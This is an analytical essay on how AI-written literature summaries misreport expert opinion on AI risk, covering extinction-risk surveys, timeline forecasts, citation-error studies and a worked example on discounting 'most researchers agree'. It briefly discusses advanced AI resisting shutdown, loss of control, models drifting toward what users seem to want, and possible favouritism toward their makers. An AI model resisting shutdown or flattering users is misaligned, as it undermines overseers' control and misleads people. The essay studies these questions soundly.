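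Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who argue that talk of speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. They object to how people use the survey, so they could be right even if the 5 percent figure were correct.

A different group gave a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where organisers asked the audience nearly the same question. The median answer before the event was in the range from 40 to 60 percent. The difference is unsurprising, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and answered more than two years after the researchers did. But the phrase "people surveyed about AI risk" describes this audience as well as it describes the 1,321 researchers.

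### What counts as a catastrophe?

Newer surveys use different questions, so their results are hard to compare with older ones. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published on 7 November 2026, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress and 38 percent faster. Opinion may well have shifted, but AI Impacts had asked respondents which speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and had not offered stopping as an option.

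For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The result therefore describes much less severe harm than a 5 percent chance of extinction does, though it sounds far more alarming. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and forecasters, uses a much higher threshold. It asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

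A search for "catastrophic risk from AI" could return all of these. If a tool summarized them as "experts see a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe," the summary would be accurate for one kind of catastrophe but badly wrong for another.

This confusion is easy with the figure 10 percent, which was the median answer on loss of control, the threshold in "at least a 10 percent chance", and the models' median in Kauk's study. It also appears in estimates by individuals. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* put one employee's view in a headline in September 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. These five figures measure different things, even though together they look like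 agreement. People also often pick 10 percent when they mean that something is unlikely but still worth worrying about.

Terms for advanced AI cause similar trouble. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people read the questions. Even the 2047 date depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they have to fit a curve to each person's three estimates and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement.

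### Few outcomes, and forecasts that date quickly

No one will be able to check the 5 percent forecast against an outcome the way Meehl checked clinicians' predictions against parole records. No one would be left to check it if humanity died out, and survival would barely test it, because a 5 percent forecast already implies that humanity will probably survive.

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, and a few can already be compared with results. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years later, in November 2026. The researchers thought success was as likely as not by the 27-year mark, so they allowed for an earlier date, but the forecast was still far off.

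Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. Two of them later checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and they raised the figure to about 75 percent when more data came in. They were grading their own work, but they had made the predictions specific enough for others to grade too.

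A summary could report this record next to each forecast, which would help readers decide whom to believe about how fast AI will improve. The record would help much less in judging danger, because someone can be right about the pace of improvement and wrong about whether AI will turn against people.

Forecasts also go out of date faster than most literature does. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its views repeatedly during 2026. In the spring, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much", but less than three months later those timelines changed a great deal. An AI summary written in October from the August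 post would have been out of date within weeks.

Old figures stay in circulation. In 2025, Field gave a date of 2061, which matches AI Impacts' survey from 2016, although AI Impacts had published a date of 2047 in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still lists 2047 among its key findings, though it gives the year of the survey. A tool that ranks papers partly by citations would favour the old survey over a three-week-old blog post that supersedes parts of it.

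### Averaging 2028 and 2040

A tool that summarizes expert opinion may combine forecasts from experts who disagree, such as those in two publications from November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), published on 10 November, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that update, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040.

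Suppose a tool has to report when experts expect AI to surpass people. The first forecast is centred on 50 percent, so its middle date is about the start of 2028. Averaging this with Erdil's 2040 gives 2034, and the tool writes, "Experts expect AI to surpass human abilities in the mid-2030s." Neither side thinks this, so an adviser who plans for 2034 has a plan that suits neither view. The first forecast implies an even chance that AI will already have been ahead for six years by then, while Erdil's implies that 2034 is more likely than not to be too early.

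The average also hides the reason for the disagreement. According to Erdil, they disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research could keep making each other much better without more computing hardware. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. Readers who know this can look for evidence on that point, but readers told only "mid-2030s" wouldn't know that it matters.

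The two dates refer to different events. The AI Futures forecast is about AI that could do all white-collar work, while full automation would presumably also include physical work such as plumbing. A person could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2040. The AI Futures forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, a condition that a summary could easily omit.

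Comparing the dates therefore exaggerates the disagreement in one way. When Patel compared the two men's probabilities for the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo's was above 50 percent and Erdil's was "around 20%". Patel's figure for Erdil is the top of the range Erdil gives in the transcript. Both men agreed that this was not a huge difference and that the world needs a plan in either case. A good summary would report this shared conclusion as well as the gap.

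Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast date means. Many people took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads most of the rest thinly over the next 30 years, 2027 is the most likely year, but superhuman AI will probably arrive later.

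A tool could make the opposite mistake to averaging and report that forecasters have independently converged on very short timelines. Three days after the AI Futures update, Patel described a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Both relied on a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and it is the first evidence Patel presents. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research.

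People should change their minds when good new evidence appears, so it's no surprise that several did in the same week. But if METR's estimate is wrong, they are all wrong for the same reason. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Patel also cites AI's progress in mathematics, so the essay and the forecast don't rest on exactly the same evidence, but they count for much less than two independent sources.

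### A small field that publishes on blogs

Most of these forecasts appeared on blogs and most of the papers on preprint servers, where authors can post work before journal review. This is partly why the field can react within days, but it also means that texts change after people have cited them. The 65 percent figure in Lifland and Kokotajlo's review and the year in *AI 2027* now both have corrections beside them that early readers did not see.

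AI Impacts published its 2022 survey results as a blog post, and blames some of the misunderstandings about the survey on the post's terseness. The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, followed in 2025. The preprint's abstract stated that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The journal abstract is a little more careful and begins that sentence with "Depending on how we asked", which makes clear that the range comes from different questions. A tool that reads only the preprint's abstract misses this qualification.

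Informal publication can also bring mistakes to light quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would later say that AI had most closely matched a given scenario. Its report presented the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. The blogger titotal described the mistake in a forum post, *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, and the institute changed the wording. A journal might have taken a year to print the correction. But an AI tool that had already stored the original report, or that doesn't search forums, would keep repeating the error.

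The same people also appear in many places. Tegmark, who retold the 2022 figure in *Time*, and Kokotajlo are both thanked for help with the 2023 survey. Nanda, whose estimate made the news, is one of the survey respondents who agreed to be named. The survey, a newspaper interview and a forecast therefore shouldn't be counted as if three separate groups had produced them. This overlap is no reason to distrust the survey itself, because a single respondent makes no difference to a median of more than a thousand answers. Citations showed who relied on whom in Greenberg's network, but here much of that information is in acknowledgements and job histories, which an AI summary is unlikely to mention.

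### Companies that write the research and build the summariser

Paul Christiano's career shows how closely the roles are connected. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, then AI safety at a US government institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. In the interview, speaking as a private citizen, he gave a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. A reader who sees this estimate in a ChatGPT report might want to know that Christiano helps govern the company that makes ChatGPT.

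Such a connection could create bias in either direction. An AI company has a motive to play down dangers that could bring regulation, but it also has a motive to play up how powerful its technology is, which talk of extinction does. People who work at AI companies often sincerely believe in the risk, and some of the highest public estimates come from them.

A more definite problem is that much of the data comes from Anthropic. Several of the methods behind the AI Futures forecast use the company's figures, including a chart of how much of its research is automated and its staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's report is an outside check, based on three months inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others speed up. So an adviser who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, how soon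 AI will automate research may get a report that rests largely on Anthropic's figures, which outsiders can't fully check, even if every statement in it is true.

A separate question is whether models favour their makers, or AI in general. Kauk's results are slightly reassuring about favouritism towards AI in general. A model trained to make AI look safe would presumably give a low probability of extinction, but the median model's estimate was twice the median researcher's, though lower than the researchers' mean, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, and more expensive models gave higher estimates than cheap ones. Kauk did not ask models to compare companies, so favouritism towards a particular maker could exist without appearing in these results.

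Testers could fairly easily check directly whether a tool's summaries are more favourable when the work seems to come from its own maker. They could swap the company names in half the copies of a set of alignment papers and compare the summaries. They could also use the same papers to test for overgeneralisation, if alignment researchers first recorded what each one claims.

### How a panel can report disagreement

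A summary can describe how experts disagree instead of averaging their views. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws on Field's survey to describe two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The average of the two is about 10 percent, half the worried group's figure and more than 80 times the sceptical group's.

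The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, rather than giving a single probability. Some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

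Like other negotiated texts, though, the panel's report is vague, and "some" could mean a tenth of experts or half of them. Bengio, who is also a named respondent to the AI Impacts survey, is well known for being worried himself. The survey shows how many people gave each answer but not why. A tool with access to both could report the range of answers from the survey and the reasons from the panel. Nothing about the subject prevents this, but the tool would have to treat the disagreement as the finding.

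## How much should a researcher discount an AI summary?

Until AI tools report disagreement as a finding, an adviser who reads that "most researchers agree" has to decide how far to believe it. A *discount* is how much less the adviser's belief should move than if they took the summary at its word. A 100 percent discount means the summary should not change the adviser's belief at all. No single discount suits a whole summary, because one paragraph can contain a quotation, a paraphrase and a claim about what a field thinks.

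### Quotations, paraphrases and "experts agree"

A quotation needs hardly any discount, because a reader can search the paper for the words. After finding them, the reader only needs to check whether the surrounding sentences change the meaning.

Paraphrases need more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three AI models had given while answering biomedical research questions. All of the cited papers existed. They fully supported the claim in 37 percent of cases and partly supported it in 47 percent, and in 16 percent the model had cited the wrong paper. (A different judging model put that last figure at 11 percent.)

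It is hard to spot when a source only partly supports a claim. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) describe a review of research on food systems that they had Claude write. Claude correctly stated that conservation work provides less than 10 percent of income for 81 percent of participating Dutch farms, and used this to question whether market-based approaches can work. The cited paper had used the same figures to show that subsidies were essential, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong.

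The claim that "experts agree" needs the largest discount, because there is no page to check it against and the three tools tested in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* all overstated agreement. Models make a similar mistake when they report whether anyone has already studied a question. In one test in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that an earlier paper came close to the question. Elsewhere in the same study, between 58 and 90 percent of such errors, depending on the system, appeared alongside a statement that the question was still open. So a cautious sentence doesn't mean the rest of the paragraph is accurate.

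### A worked example

Nobody has measured how often tools report agreement that doesn't exist, so all the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the adviser starts out thinking it 50 percent likely that experts agree that advanced AI will resist shutdown. The tool reports agreement 90 percent of the time when it exists and 60 percent of the time when it does not. After reading such a report, the adviser should put the probability of agreement at

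(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60 percent.

The adviser also needs a view on how much expert agreement says about the claim itself. Suppose the claim is 70 percent likely to be true if experts agree and 50 percent likely otherwise. Before the report, the adviser's belief in the claim was halfway between these, at 60 percent. Afterwards it should be

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62 percent.

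A reader who fully trusts the report treats agreement as certain and moves 10 points, to 70 percent. The adviser should move only 2 points, which is a discount of 80 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often the tool reports agreement that isn't there:

| Tool reports agreement when there is none | Belief that experts agree | Belief in the claim | Discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 50% | 60% | 100% |
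| 60% | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | 70% | 2% |

Making the tool better at reporting agreement where it exists hardly helps. If it did so every time, instead of 90 percent of the time, belief in the claim would rise only from 62 to 62.5 percent. An adviser choosing between tools should therefore check how each one describes fields known to be divided.

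The same tool gives more information when it reports that experts are divided. It reports division 40 percent of the time when experts are divided and 10 percent of the time when they agree. A report of division therefore lowers the probability that experts agree from 50 to 20 percent, and belief in the claim from 60 to 54 percent, three times the change that a report of agreement produces.

All of this assumes that expert opinion is the only evidence the summary offers about the claim. If the summary also describes an experiment on shutdown, the adviser can look it up and weigh it separately.

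### Six checks, in order

A check is worth doing if its result would probably be different if the experts didn't agree. Suppose a summary passes a check 90 percent of the time when the experts agree and 50 percent of the time when they don't. Passing would raise the adviser's confidence that they agree from 60 percent to 73 percent. Confirming that the five cited papers exist would barely raise it, because they would almost certainly exist either way.

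The first check is to trace the claim to its primary data. The adviser opens each cited paper, finds the relevant passage, and follows any further citations to the original observations, experiment or survey. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them. Many claims about future AI systems will turn out to rest on an argument instead of data, and then the adviser has to judge the argument.

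*CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep research reports, has useful rules for this step. Its judging model decides whether the cited source supports the claim, and then separately whether all the available evidence does. Finding a better source later doesn't change the verdict on the original citation. The adviser can use the first judgment to assess the tool's reliability and the second to assess the claim. Failing to obtain a source doesn't count against the claim, which is sensible because a dead link may be invented or may point to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that even systems with search invented 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited, but it also cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible.

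The next step is to count the independent origins. If three of the five papers rely on an experiment in the fourth, and the fifth comes from the same laboratory, the adviser has close to one source. The formula for the effective number of sources requires a correlation that nobody knows, but a rough count is usually enough.

The next step is to compare scope and date. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map opinion on why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The favoured explanation differed between families of materials, and one that dominated the early literature later became one of several competing explanations. A summary reporting "the consensus" would have to specify which materials and which decade. On the shutdown question, the adviser would check what kind of system each paper tested or assumed,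 and when.

Tools can help with these comparisons. In the study of claims about earlier research, each system also checked its own claims against the papers. The systems rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Of the claims they kept, 64 percent were right, compared with 32 percent before the check. This is a big improvement for very little effort, but the sample is small and more than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong.

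The fourth check is to search for dissent, using words that sceptics would use. In the food systems study, the first author, Lahlou, tested the review process by deliberately not telling the others about a relevant theory outside the mainstream, and the process missed it. An adviser who knows of a serious sceptic can run a similar test by checking whether the summary mentions that person before asking about them. If the sceptic is missing, the search was too narrow, but finding one doesn't show that the field is divided, since almost every claim has a few dissenters.

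The fifth check is to ask the question both ways. The adviser might ask in one new conversation whether experts expect AI to resist shutdown, and in another whether they doubt it. If both replies begin "most researchers agree", the tool probably based its answer on the wording of the question.

If the replies merely differ, the wording may not be to blame. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers pointed in the same direction 72.0 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers matched only 76.2 percent of the time. Most of the inconsistency would therefore have appeared without any change in wording. (Another model judged the direction of each answer, so some of it may be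 judging error.)

The problem looks worse in *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine small and medium-sized open models and found that a model could be accurate on average yet get almost no case right in all its versions. But this is a strict test, because each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6 percent of cases. On settled topics, reversing the question may change very little. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that sceptical wording did not push three open models towards false balance on climate change, vaccines or evolution.

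Rerunning the same question comes last, although it is the easiest check and the one people are most likely to start with. The adviser learns something important if the second answer differs, but little if it agrees, because the same model wrote both. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) points out that two differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so the adviser should compare conclusions, not phrasing.

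It also helps to compare the source lists. Pykälä and Kaski could not tell whether their ten reports differed because the tool found different pages or because it summarised them differently. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) separated these two causes for Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws on Reddit posts. When two runs used identical sources, the text was nearly identical about 90 percent of the time in large communities, and almost all the variation came from the search. Two runs used identical sources 42 percent of the time in large communities and 25 percent in small ones. Alignment is a small field too, but its papers aren't Reddit posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

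### How many citations to check

A long report may have a hundred citations, and nobody will trace them all. Suppose an adviser picks ten at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

If ten checks find no errors, up to 26 percent of the citations could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty clean checks lower that limit to about 10 percent, and sixty to about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly this limit. If a summary has only five citations, the adviser can check them all and doesn't need statistics.

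If a tool cites the wrong paper 16 percent of the time, as in *OpenBioRQ*, ten random checks will find no wrong papers almost one time in five. An adviser who checked whether each citation fully supported its claim would have noticed a problem almost immediately, since only 37 percent of the citations in *OpenBioRQ* would have passed. How strictly an adviser checks citations can therefore matter more than how many they check.

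The calculation assumes that the adviser picks the citations at random and that errors don't cluster. Picking the ones that look doubtful is a good way to find errors but gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Sampling also doesn't help much with a claim like "most researchers agree", because a summary may contain only one such sentence, and a hundred accurate citations would not establish that it is true.

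### What published guidance offers

The most developed guidance comes from people who write systematic reviews. RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis) makes recommendations for everyone involved in these reviews, from authors to software developers. According to slides published by the National Academies, its developers ran a survey, posted a first version in September 2024, and expanded it to three papers in 2025. In November 2025, four organisations that publish or support systematic reviews, including Cochrane, endorsed its aims. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains what this means for authors, who remain responsible for the whole review and must declare any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This includes drafting text that summarises the overall strength of the evidence,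 which would cover "most researchers agree". Authors should report the tool's name, version and date, why they think it is good enough for the task, and any interest they have in it.

These are good rules, and they leave room for AI. The statement notes that one person screening abstracts alone has an estimated 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggests that AI could serve as a second screener. But the rules cover what authors should disclose, and a chatbot's answer has no author to disclose anything to the adviser reading it. The rules also don't specify how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane acknowledges that there is no consensus on how correct a review should be, even for reviews written only by humans.

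The endorsement also shows how counting articles can overstate the number of independent sources. Four organisations signed the statement and four journals published it, so a search could return four articles supporting RAISE that all contain the same text. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote the RAISE recommendations, as the statement discloses.

NUSAP is older and more ambitious. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed it to show how good a number is as well as how large. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the margin of error, assessment is an overall grade for the number's reliability, and pedigree records how people arrived at it. Spread and reliability need separate entries because estimates can agree closely and still be far from the truth. The 241 language models that gave similar probabilities of extinction had a small spread,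 which doesn't show that those probabilities are accurate.

Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, grade an estimate's pedigree by scoring it from 0 to 4 on theory, data and acceptance by other experts, then dividing the total by 12. They gave a forecast that the world would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 degrees over 40 years a 2 on each, and wrote it as 3 °C, ±50%, [0.5], with the grade in brackets. When a calculation multiplies two numbers, the result gets the lower of their grades.

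Under this system, the 5 percent chance of extinction from the survey of AI researchers would score 1 for data ("educated guesses") and 2 for acceptance ("competing schools"). Theory is harder to score, because a worried expert might well choose 3, for hypothesised causal mechanisms, and a sceptic 0, for mere assertion. The overall grade would then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5, depending on who did the scoring. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes charts that show such a range of scores instead of averaging it. It also lists the subjectivity of the scores and the choice of scorers among NUSAP's weaknesses.

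For an AI summary, the separate scores are more useful than the total. A claim that everyone accepts but that rests on pure guesswork scores 0, 0 and 4, for a grade of 0.33. A claim with some theory, rough data and divided experts can get the same grade. A reader needs the separate scores to see that the first claim is popular and untested, which is the kind of claim amplification produces.

Lahlou and colleagues compared six versions of their food systems review and concluded that AI is best at triage, producing quick first summaries that help researchers decide what to read properly. Using the same model and prompt, they got a mainstream, politically neutral review from papers the model had selected and a critical one from papers they had selected themselves. The two selections overlapped by only 20 percent. The critical review also left out 11 of its assigned papers, and fixing this took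 one of the researchers eight hours. The team studied a single topic and judged its own work, so the details may not apply elsewhere, but the main difficulty probably does. Lahlou and colleagues observe that people need to know a literature well to notice a tool's mistakes. Advisers usually turn to the tool because they lack that knowledge.

### Is discounting an excuse?

One objection is that teaching people to discount AI summaries by 80 percent mainly gives them a respectable reason to ignore unwelcome findings. A lobbyist can cite studies of overgeneralisation to dismiss "most researchers are worried about AI", and a campaigner can cite the same studies to dismiss "most researchers think extinction unlikely".

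Discounting reports selectively can do more damage than trusting all of them. Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident in a claim and sees ten independent reports, five for it and five against. Each favours its side by 1.5 to 1, the strength of the tool's report of agreement in the worked example. The reports cancel out, so a reader who weighs them equally stays at 50 percent, even if they overrate all ten by the same amount. A reader who welcomes the claim, and so counts the five supporting reports at their proper strength but ignores the rest, ends at 88 percent.

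An adviser can avoid favouring welcome conclusions by setting the discount before seeing the result. This means writing down how often a given tool probably reports agreement that isn't there, then using that figure whatever the tool reports about AI risk. Costanza and colleagues similarly wanted NUSAP to help everyone using a number evaluate it in roughly the same way. The adviser can also decide in advance to trace ten randomly chosen citations in every report, so that welcome conclusions get as much scrutiny as unwelcome ones. Human sources need the same treatment, including bloggers the adviser likes.

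Researchers also need to fix the number of reruns and follow-up questions in advance, because a tool may drift towards what the user seems to want. Without a limit, an adviser can keep asking until the answer feels right and disregard all the earlier ones. After Claude had read the researchers' own, more critical version of the food systems review, its drafts grew steadily more radical, until one suggested that real change might require "land occupations, seed sovereignty movements, food riots". When Lahlou asked it to tone this down, it did. Yun and colleagues found that opposite wording lowered the agreement between answers by 3 points for single questions but by almost 8 in longer conversations.

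Reports can be discounted evenly and still move belief by different amounts. In the worked example, a report of division moves belief three times as far as a report of agreement. That is fair as long as the adviser discounts "most researchers agree that AI is dangerous" and "most researchers agree that AI is safe" by the same amount.

A researcher can also discount a summary too much. If a tool is even slightly more likely to report agreement when experts agree than when they don't, its report of agreement is never a reason to believe in agreement less. Someone who doubts a claim more because an AI summary supports it has discounted the summary by more than 100 percent. Discounting a summary also shouldn't weaken what the researcher knows from other sources. Someone who already has good grounds to think that biologists accept evolution can heavily discount a summary on the subject and still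 be just as sure.

Lower confidence in a claim doesn't always justify acting differently. The adviser in the example ends up 62 percent confident that advanced AI will resist shutdown, and the trusting reader 70 percent. Both have ample reason to want a reliable way to switch such systems off.
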